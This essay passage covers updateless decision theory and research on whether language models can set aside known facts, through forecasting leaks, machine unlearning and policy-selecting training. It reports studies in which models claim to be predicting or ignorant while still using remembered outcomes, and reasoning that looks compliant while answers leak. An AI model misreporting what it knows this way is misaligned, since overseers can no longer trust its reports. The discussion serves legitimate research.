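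The apparently enormous margin in the bomb case depends on a tiny probability. Suppose the earlier state had given one chance in a thousand that Omega was a fraud who plants a bomb whatever people would do. Taking the left box would then have meant a one in a thousand risk of burning to death, and almost anyone would rather clean up glitter than take that risk. The story rules this out by stipulating Omega's error rate. An agent that had to work out that rate for itself would be doing so in front of a bomb it had considered almost impossible, and it should probably first suspect that it has misunderstood the situation.

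### Committing in advance

A person who expects to meet Omega can avoid reconstruction by making a binding commitment before the coin lands. The relevant credences are then the ones the person currently holds, and committing is often the right choice under ordinary decision theory. Later, the person only needs to remember the commitment and have a way to keep it, such as money left with a lawyer.

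How early the commitment has to come depends on the agent's decision theory. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, Omega makes its prediction from a copy of the agent taken at a particular time. A causal agent will commit to paying before Omega makes the copy, because the commitment will affect what the copy does. Once the copy exists, the causal agent will refuse to commit, even if the coin hasn't been tossed, because nothing it does can change the copy. An evidential agent will still commit after the copy is made if it regards its own choice as good evidence of the copy's, but it will refuse once it has seen tails.

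A specific commitment also covers only what the agent foresaw. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This covers the blackmailer, Omega's coin and games that nobody has invented yet. But when the agent meets a game it did not foresee, it must still work out what it would have committed to before it knew the outcome, and it needs its earlier credences to do that. The post quotes a 2019 description by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in which an updateless agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

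An agent that cannot reconstruct its earlier epistemic state properly has an additional reason to commit early. Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory would recommend that an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar go there and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she arrives. The theory ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, regardless of whether she will. A gambler who knows that hindsight will distort the estimate of the old credence is in a similar position. Reconstructing that credence and paying if it is high enough would be an excellent policy if followed, but this gambler will refuse to pay when the time comes.

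A written record has some of the advantages of both methods. Before the match, the gambler can write down a credence of 0.5 in a home win without committing to anything. If Omega later makes an offer, the gambler can compare 0.5 with the threshold for whatever prize Omega names. A promise to pay in one particular game would not allow this. The gambler would still have to reconstruct credences that the note omits, such as those about Omega's reliability or, if the offer depends on it, the number of goals.

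## Tests of whether people and language models can ignore what they know

People are bad at reconstructing an earlier credence, but a gambler who wrote it down before the match doesn't have to. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how probable they would have thought it beforehand. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites work on this *hindsight bias* going back to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports that the difficulty remains when experimenters tell people to overcome it or reward them for pretending not to know. A judge who has read an unlawfully obtained confession may therefore be unable to set it aside just by trying.

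Nobody can make a person unlearn the confession to see what verdict they would have reached, but researchers can come closer to this with a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. If the fact is in the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model, they can ask a fresh copy the same question without the fact. If the model learned the fact in training, they can compare its answers when told to ignore the fact with its answers about events that happened after its training data ended. *Simulated ignorance* is a model's behaviour when it is told to answer as if it lacked knowledge it has, and *true ignorance* is its behaviour on matters absent from its training data.

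### Forecasting events the model has read about

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training data had ended. The models gave a probability for each question, both with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that follows the instruction is simulating ignorance on the earlier questions but is actually ignorant of the answers to the later ones, so if the instruction works, its forecasts should be about equally good on both sets.

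The researchers measured this with the *Brier score*, the scoring rule Howson appealed to, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48 per cent of this gap overall. It closed 91 per cent on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage in the training data.

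The models' written reasoning seldom revealed the leak. Among the exceptions was a forecast by Gemini 2.5 Flash of whether any country would join NATO in 2023, in which it listed the parliaments that had ratified the new member and gave a probability of 1. But when the models reasoned step by step under the instruction, an automated check found no reference to later events in about 98 per cent of their reasoning, and their forecasts on the earlier questions were still too good.

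Three of the nine models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Their reasoning was slightly cleaner than that of the other six (98.8 per cent against 98.2), but the gap between their scores on the two sets of questions was larger (0.086 against 0.064). When the researchers asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra training rewards a model both for correct answers and for reasoning that looks compliant, so it learns to justify an answer it already knows. That is possible, but with only three such models, the larger gap could also be because these three remember more.

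### Were the later questions just harder?

The two conditions use different questions, so the later ones might have been harder to forecast. Predictions that human forecasters on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of only 0.011.

The table that reports these human scores also gives the models' average scores, 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. It labels the 0.11 as simulated ignorance, but that label is probably wrong. The paper's opening diagram gives 0.11 as the score with no instruction, and the other results are consistent with the diagram. Under the instruction, the remaining gap was 0.086 for three models and 0.064 for six, an average of about 0.07. If that was 52 per cent of the original gap, the original gap was about 0.14, close to the difference between 0.11 and 0.24.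 The models' score on the earlier questions under the instruction was therefore probably about 0.17. The remaining gap of 0.07 is about half the gap in the table, but still about six times the human gap.

The human scores do not account for another difference between the two sets. A model that used only what was known in January 2023 would be forecasting about a year ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones, so it might do worse on the later ones even if nothing leaked. The human forecasters did not have this problem because they made their predictions when each question opened.

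Comparing two models on the same questions avoids the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data extended past the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 is not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also became sharply worse at the end of its own training data, rather than at a date common to both. This is strong evidence that much of the gap comes from remembered outcomes.

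### How far a leak moves a credence

A Brier score averages over many questions, so it does not show how far any one credence has moved. Suppose that the outcome y pulls every forecast toward itself with the same weight k, as in the football example, where q is the credence that the model would have had in true ignorance:

forecast = (1 − k) × q + k × y

The distance between forecast and outcome is then multiplied by 1 − k, and the Brier score by (1 − k)². For the score to fall from 0.24 to 0.17, k must be about 0.16. A credence of 0.5 in a home win would then drop to 0.42 if the home team lost, which is low enough to make the gambler refuse in the $120 game.

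But the same average would result if the model recalled the outcome perfectly on 29 per cent of the questions and ignored it completely on the rest. Adjusting every forecast by the same amount would not correct for this, because most forecasts would need no correction and the others would contain no information about the earlier credence.

Li and colleagues tested only instructions, and only on yes-or-no questions. They also never observed the credence a model would have had on an earlier question without knowing the answer. Their results show that the reconstructed credences are too accurate as a group, so they cannot all be right. The results do not show what any individual credence should have been.

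### Denying knowledge and using it

A model's own account of what it knows is not a reliable check either. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated facts about the American economy, such as share prices and inflation rates. For each fact, the model chose from a list in which every value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model already knew the outcome and once with a statement that it was predicting. The researchers then repeated the question with an added instruction to answer as if it were the end of the previous month.

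With this instruction, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome in 1 per cent of its answers, down from 39 per cent. Its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent, while guessing would have given about 27 per cent. For example, it labelled its answer about Intel's closing price for January 2021 as a prediction and chose the correct figure of $55.51. On events after its knowledge cutoff, its accuracy was only 39 per cent.

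This experiment compares the same facts with and without the instruction, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. But a choice among four values is a crude measure of credence. A model that lowered its credence in the right value from 0.95 to 0.40 and divided the rest equally among the other three would still choose the right value. The unchanged accuracy shows that GPT-5 kept using what it knew, but GPT-5 could have set aside part of that knowledge.

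*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on opinions, which have no right answer for a model to reveal. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models played survey respondents who rated obscure products and organizations from 1 to 7. The researchers matched each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the dietary supplement psyllium husk. When the prompt said that the respondents had never heard of a real item, they always said they didn't know it when asked. But they still rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the invented ones.

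If the models had ignored what they knew, the two ratings should have been about the same. For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero, but only because two opposite effects cancelled out. The models rated real items 0.36 points lower when the question was about a hazard and 0.44 points higher when it was about a company or organization. Part of the difference could come from the names, since a real name may sound more trustworthy than an invented one even to someone who knows neither.

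Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, also look for leaks without needing to know the right answer. They give a model some economic statistics, tell it to use no other information from after a certain date, and ask for an interest rate forecast. In one example, the model must forecast the American rate for May 2006 using three figures from 2005 and no other information from after May 2002. They then give it the same figures but ask for a forecast for a date long after the model's release. A model that relied only on the permitted information should give much the same forecast for both dates, but none of the models they tested did.

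In their example, the model Kimi K2 reasoned entirely from the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast the actual rate, 5 per cent. The reply does not show whether the model remembered the rate. Only the comparison with the fake date can reveal a leak, and even that is not conclusive, because a careful forecaster might answer differently if told that decades had passed since the information ended.

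### Facts that matter only indirectly

How well an instruction to ignore a fact works depends on how the fact relates to the question. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if their knowledge ended in a given year. When a question was directly about the later fact, such as who was president, the models switched to the older answer in about 82.5 per cent of cases. The instruction worked in about 70 per cent of cases for words whose meaning had changed.

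It succeeded in only 19.2 per cent of cases when the question was about something the later fact had caused. One question, put to a model whose knowledge supposedly ended in 2018, was when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, but knowledge of the pandemic makes a model likely to answer 2021. To answer 2020, it has to connect the postponement to the pandemic and disregard both.

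Models trained to reason did much better in these cases. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 70 per cent of them and OpenAI's o3 in about 50, while the ordinary models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded in between 12 and 20. Gao and colleagues counted a success when the model chose the older of two answers. Their experiment and that of Li and colleagues measure different things, which may explain why Li and colleagues found larger leaks in reasoning models. A model can work out that it should choose the older answer and still be influenced by the known outcome when it has to give a probability.

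More reasoning can also make a model worse at ignoring what it knows. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same kind of causal question, and asking it to think step by step cut its success rate from 50 to 25 per cent. They suspect that reasoning at length leads the model to recall events after its cutoff. Having the model first restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before it raised the rate to 66 per cent.

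On a separate test of historical events, this method raised Llama 3.3's success rate from 72 to 89.5 per cent. In every question, the model had to say whether an event had ever occurred, answering as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of the event. The right answer was therefore always no, and a model that denied every event would have had a perfect score. The test shows that a model can learn to deny an event, which is much easier than working out how probable the event would have seemed beforehand.

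### When the fact is in the prompt

When a fact is in the prompt, researchers can remove it and see how the model answers without it. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions of people applying for such things as loans and promotions, and asked whether to approve them. They compared each model's answers when the description included the person's race and gender with its answers when those details were left out. They measured the answers by the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a change of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

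Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 on average. When the researchers asked it to decide as it would have without that information, its answers were 9.24 away from the ones it gave when the information was left out. For Qwen, the distance grew from 1.34 to 5.46. The request partly reduced the differences between groups, but it also made both models more likely to say yes to everyone. A model can therefore treat groups more equally while moving further from the answers it gave without the information. These distances don't necessarily mean that many decisions changed, because when a model is almost certain, even a large change in the odds hardly affects the probability.

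Newer models sometimes do much better. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand something said in their presence, such as where an object was hidden. Each scene had a twin with a different hidden fact. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the share of replies that mentioned the twin's fact from the share that mentioned the scene's own. Eleven smaller models with public weights had net rates of 67 per cent for speech the character could not understand and 72 per cent for speech the character could not hear. GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below about 5 per cent.

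Such restraint can depend on details that should not matter. When Zhang changed how the prompt presented the scene and worded the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 0 to 21 per cent, although GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below 1 per cent. The test also covers only what a character reveals, so a model could keep a secret perfectly and still be unable to say how likely an uninformed character would think it was.

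Jhang asked language models for probabilities and found the opposite of hindsight bias. The models read about everyday situations and rated how likely an outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that the outcome had occurred and asked them to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rated the outcomes as slightly less likely than they had without knowing. According to the statistical analysis, the average drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

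The drop may have occurred because the models overcorrected or because the two questions were worded differently. After a defeat, an agent that overcorrects would overestimate how probable a win had seemed, which is the opposite of the football gambler's error. But an error this small would rarely change a decision. Jhang's result is the best evidence so far that a model can come close to its own earlier credence, though only for commonplace situations and for a fact that it had just read. An outcome that a model has learned from thousands of articles may be much harder to set aside, because it has also shaped what the model believes about related matters.

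### Questions that give away their answers

A model may also infer the outcome from the fact that someone is asking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If researchers in 2025 test a model only on questions whose answers are already known, and this question is included, the answer must be no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set had this flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another.

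Omega's request for the $100 reveals the result of the coin toss in the same way, so a person or model simulating ignorance has to set aside the reason for the question as well as its answer.

Search rankings can also leak later information to forecasting systems that use the web. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. The pages may well have been old, but later events had influenced how the search engine ranked them. Similarly, hindsight can influence which notes a person chooses to read, even if all the notes are old.

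It is also hard to tell exactly where a model's knowledge ends. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that November. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date, though it could have guessed this from earlier reports. A model's knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 fell to chance after mid-2021, although its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. Some test designers now avoid simulated ignorance. The forecasting benchmark *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, excludes any question that opened before the training cutoff of the model under test.

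### Training a model to respect a cutoff

Most of these experiments used models that had no special training in ignoring what they know, so they do not show that such training would fail. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried such training in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. They first confirmed that instructions alone are fragile. Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it was that date, and less when the instruction came before the question than after it. They then trained two small models on critiques that judged whether sample answers used information from after the cutoff and explained why.

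In the smaller model, the share of leaked answers to direct questions fell from 76.75 to 0.75 per cent, and in the larger one from 69.8 to 5.8. The models improved less when writing encyclopedia-style articles as of a past date. The share of claims from after the cutoff fell from about 22 to 14 per cent in the smaller model and from 23 to 12 in the larger.

These results show that training can keep later facts out of a model's answers far better than an instruction can. It is less clear whether the trained models recovered what they would have thought without those facts. For the direct questions, the researchers counted an answer as leaked whenever it matched the true outcome. An honest forecaster, who often gets the outcome right a day before the event, would therefore score badly, while a model that declined to guess or avoided whatever it knew to be true would score very well. When the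 cutoff was one day before the event, the smaller trained model gave the true outcome in only 1.6 per cent of cases. A well-informed forecaster at the time may have got more right than that. If so, the known outcome was still influencing the model's answers by steering it away from that outcome.

To train a model for Omega's game, researchers would have to reward it for matching the credence it would have had if it had not learned a fact. If the fact is in the prompt, they can get that credence by asking a copy of the model that has not seen the fact. If the model learned the fact in training, they would need a version of the model that never learned it.

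## Restoring an earlier state in a trained system

A language model holds information in its context and its weights. The *context* is the text the model is given, such as the user's question and any accompanying documents, plus whatever the model has written so far. The *weights* are billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Together, the context and weights determine the probability of each possible next word. Restoring an earlier state requires removing the learned fact from wherever it is held. An instruction to ignore the fact only adds text to the context and leaves the fact in place, which may be why such instructions work so unreliably.

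### Facts in the context

A fact only in the context is easy to remove, as in the tests that left out applicants' race and gender. If a model plays the gambler in the football game, someone can delete the score and the request for $100 and run the same model on the match preview and Omega's rules. The resulting credence in a home win is historical if the remaining text is the conversation as it stood before the score arrived, and counterfactual if that text also includes material added later.

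Running the model without the score restores its earlier credence about the home team, but that credence may have been poor to begin with. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models shown a series of coin flips update in a broadly Bayesian way but often start from biased priors.

A fact is harder to remove once the model has acted on it. Many language models now run searches, keep notes and take actions over hundreds of steps. Suppose a model buying parts for a factory reads at step 40 that a supplier is bankrupt. By step 60 its notes recommend two other firms, its search results describe those firms, and it has cancelled an order. If someone deletes only the sentence about the bankruptcy, the model can easily guess it from what remains. Chihara's entangled beliefs have the same structure.

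One remedy is to cut the text at step 40, which restores a real earlier state but discards everything the agent learned afterward, including things unrelated to the supplier. If the agent has recorded what each later entry depended on, it can instead delete only the entries that depended on the bankruptcy. The resulting state is counterfactual but incomplete, because it lacks the notes the agent would have made had it kept dealing with the supplier. Rerunning the twenty steps could supply those notes, but the searches would now return different pages, and the supplier has already received the cancellation.

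Text that users never see can also reveal the fact. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated knowledge cutoff was November 2024. Someone testing how well that model could forecast the 2024 election without knowing the result would have unknowingly given it the answer.

### Saved copies and models trained on dated text

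Training spreads a fact's effects across weights that also carry other knowledge, so nobody can delete the fact as they would a sentence. The simplest solution is to use a copy of the model saved before it learned the fact, which supplies historical credences. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's release date strictly limits what its weights can contain, as long as the developer does not change them afterward. A copy released before the match therefore cannot contain the score, whatever its stated cutoff.

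The old copy also lacks everything else the model has learned since, including any improvement in its judgment. This is a problem for a physicist who wants to leave out one fact and keep modern views on everything else, but not for an updateless agent that has chosen a past date for its earlier state. Giving the old copy a file of later developments, with the fact and its consequences left out, can reduce the loss. This is the same method as Skyrms's diary, with the saved weights as the prior and the file as the list of entries, and somebody still has to decide which entries to omit.

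A developer without a saved copy of the earlier model can train a new one using only text up to a certain date. The present model never held the new model's credences, but they may approximate what a model of that date would have believed. This method depends on the text being dated correctly. Paleka and colleagues found a web page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. They also mention the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a model trained on "1999 data" could learn something that nobody outside the company knew in 1999. Later information can also enter if the developer applies the cutoff to the main body of text but then trains the model further on more recent user ratings.

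Training on dated text would not settle the Mercury case either. The physicist would still have to choose among the same dates, and a model trained only on text from before the anomaly was known would have far less to learn from.

### Retraining without the fact

A developer can remove one fact and keep the rest by deleting the relevant documents from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. This is the standard definition of *exact unlearning*. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and S the documents to remove, the developer computes A(D without S). The resulting model has counterfactual credences by construction, since it is what the same procedure would have produced if S had never been in the data.

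Retraining a model without certain documents removes only what it knew because of them, so it may still know a fact they contained. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns to recognize shapes. If a developer removes two circles and a star from the training data, the retrained model still recognizes circles, because many others remain, but no longer recognizes the star. A model retrained without the report of a football match may likewise infer the score from the league table and the next week's interviews.

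In 2020, Feldman proposed a measure of how much a model's answer depends on having seen a particular example. The score is the probability that the model gives the recorded answer when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score is high for a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair, since a model is unlikely to give that answer without having seen the example. It is low for a fact that a thousand other documents imply. The physicist wants to make the same comparison for Mercury's anomaly, using credences with and without knowledge of the anomaly.

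To remove the fact itself, a developer would have to delete every document that reflects it. Triantafillou and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this larger task and call the smaller one "untraining". They admit that listing all the relevant documents may be impossible in practice. In some studies they discuss, methods designed for a complete list of corrupted examples failed badly when the list was incomplete.

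Retraining also gives a slightly different model each time, because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare the distribution of models that an unlearning method might produce with the distribution that retraining might produce. If ten retrained models give estimates of the chance of a home win ranging from 0.4 to 0.6, some of those estimates would justify paying in the $120 game and others would justify refusing. Averaging the estimates is reasonable because this variation is unrelated to the score.

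The main obstacle to retraining is the amount of computation it takes. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls it computationally intractable for large language models, and a gambler would need a new run for every fact it wanted to set aside. Researchers do retrain models in small experiments. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), the benchmark TOFU teaches a model about invented authors and compares attempts to remove some of them with a model that never read about those authors. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), "retraining" on this benchmark means repeating only the last stage, *fine-tuning*, in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained further on a small set. That is enough for invented authors, who appear nowhere else, but it would not remove a real election or war, which appears throughout the main body of text.

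### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the trained model and try to reach the result of retraining with less computation. A common one is *gradient ascent*, which adjusts the weights to make selected text less probable, whereas ordinary training makes the text in the training data more probable. Developers often add a second goal of preserving the model's performance on other text.

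Gradient ascent can make the true answer less probable without restoring its earlier probability. Suppose that, before learning that the home team lost, a model would have given a home win a credence of 0.5. The procedure lowers the probability of the defeat, but nothing makes it stop at 0.5. If it continues until the model gives the defeat a credence of 0.2, the model will treat a home win as having been 80 per cent likely. It will then pay Omega too readily, whereas with hindsight it would have refused. To know when to stop, the developer would already need the credence that the procedure was supposed to recover.

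The result also depends on when the model learned the material. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders. The dataset that taught the model to refuse unsafe requests came first, second, third or last. They then used the same procedure to make every copy unlearn that dataset. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the learned refusals by 14.9 when the dataset had come first, but only 2.9 when it had come last. Across the experiments, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics varied by more than 20 per cent depending on the order.

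Their theorem explains why this can happen in a simpler, linear model. Two models that learned the same data in different orders have slightly different weights. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the part of this difference that affects the unwanted data. If that part is 0.01 and each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models eventually become so different that at most one of them can match the retrained model. The theorem covers only methods that use the unwanted data alone, and it does not cover models that a developer trained from the start with later removal in mind.

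Testing whether the knowledge is gone is also hard, because a model can stop giving an answer while retaining the knowledge behind it. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that scores based on a model's output cannot prove that it has forgotten anything. One stronger test is to fine-tune the model briefly and check whether it regains the knowledge faster than a model could learn it from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which a little fine-tuning on the removed text, or even on unrelated text, brought the knowledge back. In its own tests, fine-tuning on questions of the same form about different people restored the removed answers, but fine-tuning on differently worded text about the same people did not.

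Two studies suggest why. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared each layer of the models before and after unlearning and found almost no change in the first two-thirds. The models diverged only in the layers near the end, which prepare the output, and the underlying knowledge stayed "largely intact". *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that when unrelated fine-tuning brought knowledge back, the weights consistently moved along the same line as during the erasure, which random drift would not explain.

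A remaining trace matters more for privacy than for Omega's game. Someone who wants a company to delete their address wants it to be unrecoverable. The gambler only needs the model's credence in a home win to match that of a model retrained without the score, so a remaining record of the score doesn't matter if it doesn't affect that credence. But the only direct way to check is to compare the two models, and once the retrained model exists, the gambler can use it instead.

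### An uninformed copy and an informed calculator

If an uninformed copy of the model is available, an agent can combine it with the informed system so that neither has to disregard information it has. The informed system, which has the score and Omega's rules, queries the uninformed copy for the probability of a home win. It then uses that probability to calculate the value of each policy and takes the action that the best policy prescribes.

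*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar arrangement. Its test environments store an untrained copy of the agent, train the copy on an altered history, such as one in which every reward was zero, and observe what it does. The environment can then reward the real agent according to how it would have behaved under that history. The environment uses the copy much as Omega uses a simulation, whereas in the divided design the agent itself uses the copy.

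The question itself can give the answer away, as in the forecasting test about Queen Elizabeth. Suppose the informed system consults its copy after 90 per cent of home defeats but only 30 per cent of home wins, and the copy knows this. If the copy started at 0.5, the fact that someone is asking lowers its credence in a home win to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

That is low enough that the gambler would refuse in the $120 game. The copy's reasoning is correct, but its answer now depends on the result. If the system queries the copy only when Omega requests money, the credence falls to zero.

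The wording of a question can also leak the answer. One set of forecasting questions, generated from later news articles, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of the questions in that set are too specific in this way. They also found that even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80 per cent accuracy.

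The remedy is to choose the questions without using the result. For instance, a program could ask the copy the same question about every match on the season's fixture list, so that being asked would give the copy no information. The informed system should also fix the wording in advance. If the copy's answers range from 0.4 to 0.6 depending on the phrasing, a system biased toward keeping its $100 can find a phrasing that justifies refusal.

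An old copy may also lack the concepts needed to understand a question. A copy trained before 1915 would not understand "How probable is Mercury's drift if general relativity is true?" The informed system could explain the theory using the mathematics of the time, and the copy could then form a credence in it. This would be a new opinion formed under old standards, rather than one the copy already held. Some concepts are harder to translate because using them reveals the fact. A copy from 2018 cannot consider whether "the pandemic" will delay the Tokyo Olympics without learning that there was a pandemic. The system would have to ask about delays for any reason, or about pandemics in general, and work out the rest itself.

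### Training as a way to select policies

An agent might behave updatelessly without reconstructing an earlier epistemic state. *Reinforcement learning* is a form of training in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to act in ways that earned high rewards. Suppose a trainer runs Omega's original game many times with a fair coin and compares whole policies by their average result. Agents that pay after tails average $4,950 per game, and agents that refuse average nothing. If the trainer keeps the better policy, the trained agent will pay. It doesn't need a view about the earlier probability of heads, because the frequency of heads in training already affected which policy the trainer kept.

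However, most reinforcement learning does not compare whole policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 conference paper by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies algorithms that estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. It looks at how they behave in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. In the paper's example, a developer tests a self-driving car by having it drive carefully on some days, chosen at random, and aggressively on others. Careful driving looks good in the test because other drivers cannot tell which style the car is using. Once drivers know that all such cars are careful, they start to cut in front of them.

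They model Newcomb's problem in the same way. The probability that the closed box contains 10 units equals the probability that the agent takes only that box, and the open box always contains 5 units.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward when taking one | Average reward when taking both | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
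| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But in every row, taking both boxes earns 5 units more than taking one, so an algorithm that compares actions keeps moving down the table, and its average reward falls from 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm has accurate estimates and settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be best given that policy. In this game, only taking both boxes meets that condition. An algorithm that stops exploring early can get stuck on taking one box, but only because it never gets an accurate estimate of what taking both would earn.

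They contrast these algorithms with ones that assign values to policies, which earlier work had shown can learn to choose the policy with the best average. They did not settle what happens with *policy-gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. The table suggests that the standard version would also move toward taking both boxes, because it adjusts the policy by comparing the rewards of the actions it sampled, and taking both boxes comes out ahead by 5. To move up the table instead, it would have to include the policy's effect on the closed box. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the broader problem of finding the policy with the highest value once its effect on the environment is counted.

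The same difficulty is sharper in Omega's game. After tails, the model loses $100 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. After heads, it makes no choice, so a method that credits each reward to the actions before it has no decision to pay that it can reinforce. The trained model will refuse. The trainer can change this by having Omega make its prediction from a simulated run of the model on the tails scenario, and crediting the $10,000 to the choice made in that simulation. Whether training favours updateless behaviour therefore depends on how the trainer assigns credit, not only on the policy's average reward.

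Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. The agent's behaviour then reflects both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer knows that the coin landed tails and counts only what follows from that, paying gets a score of −$100. To reward paying, the overseer would have to score it from the earlier state, so the overseer has to reconstruct that state instead of the agent. Reconstructing it is trivial in a simulated coin game, but not for a real event whose earlier probability nobody recorded.

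### How language models choose in such games

Current models are good at answering questions about these problems. DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research, has 407 questions about what follows in problems like Newcomb's and another 130 about which choice a model favours. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40 per cent on the 407 questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly.

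A system can know what a theory recommends without following it, and taking one box in the standard Newcomb problem is not evidence of updateless choice. An agent that conditionalizes on everything it sees can also take one box, because it can't see inside the closed box and its choice is evidence that the million is there. The two kinds of agent can be distinguished when both boxes are transparent. A sample DTBench question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) asks whether a player in this version should buy and wear a sleep mask. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the money might benefit from a mask, because the predictor would otherwise foresee this and leave the million out. An updateless agent takes one box whether or not it sees the money, so it has no use for the mask.

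Informal tests show that a model's choice is hard to interpret. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested seven leading models in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, by asking for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem. All seven took one box. When the prize in the closed box was cut from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. The article suggests that models that switch were not reasoning from principle.

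The opposite reading seems better, because a model that keeps its answer when the expected payoffs no longer support it is more likely to be repeating a habit. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991 on average. Taking both yields 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. Taking one box is the better policy only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and took both boxes, while Grok got similar figures and still took one. But each model gave only a few answers, in one conversation, and no money depended on them.

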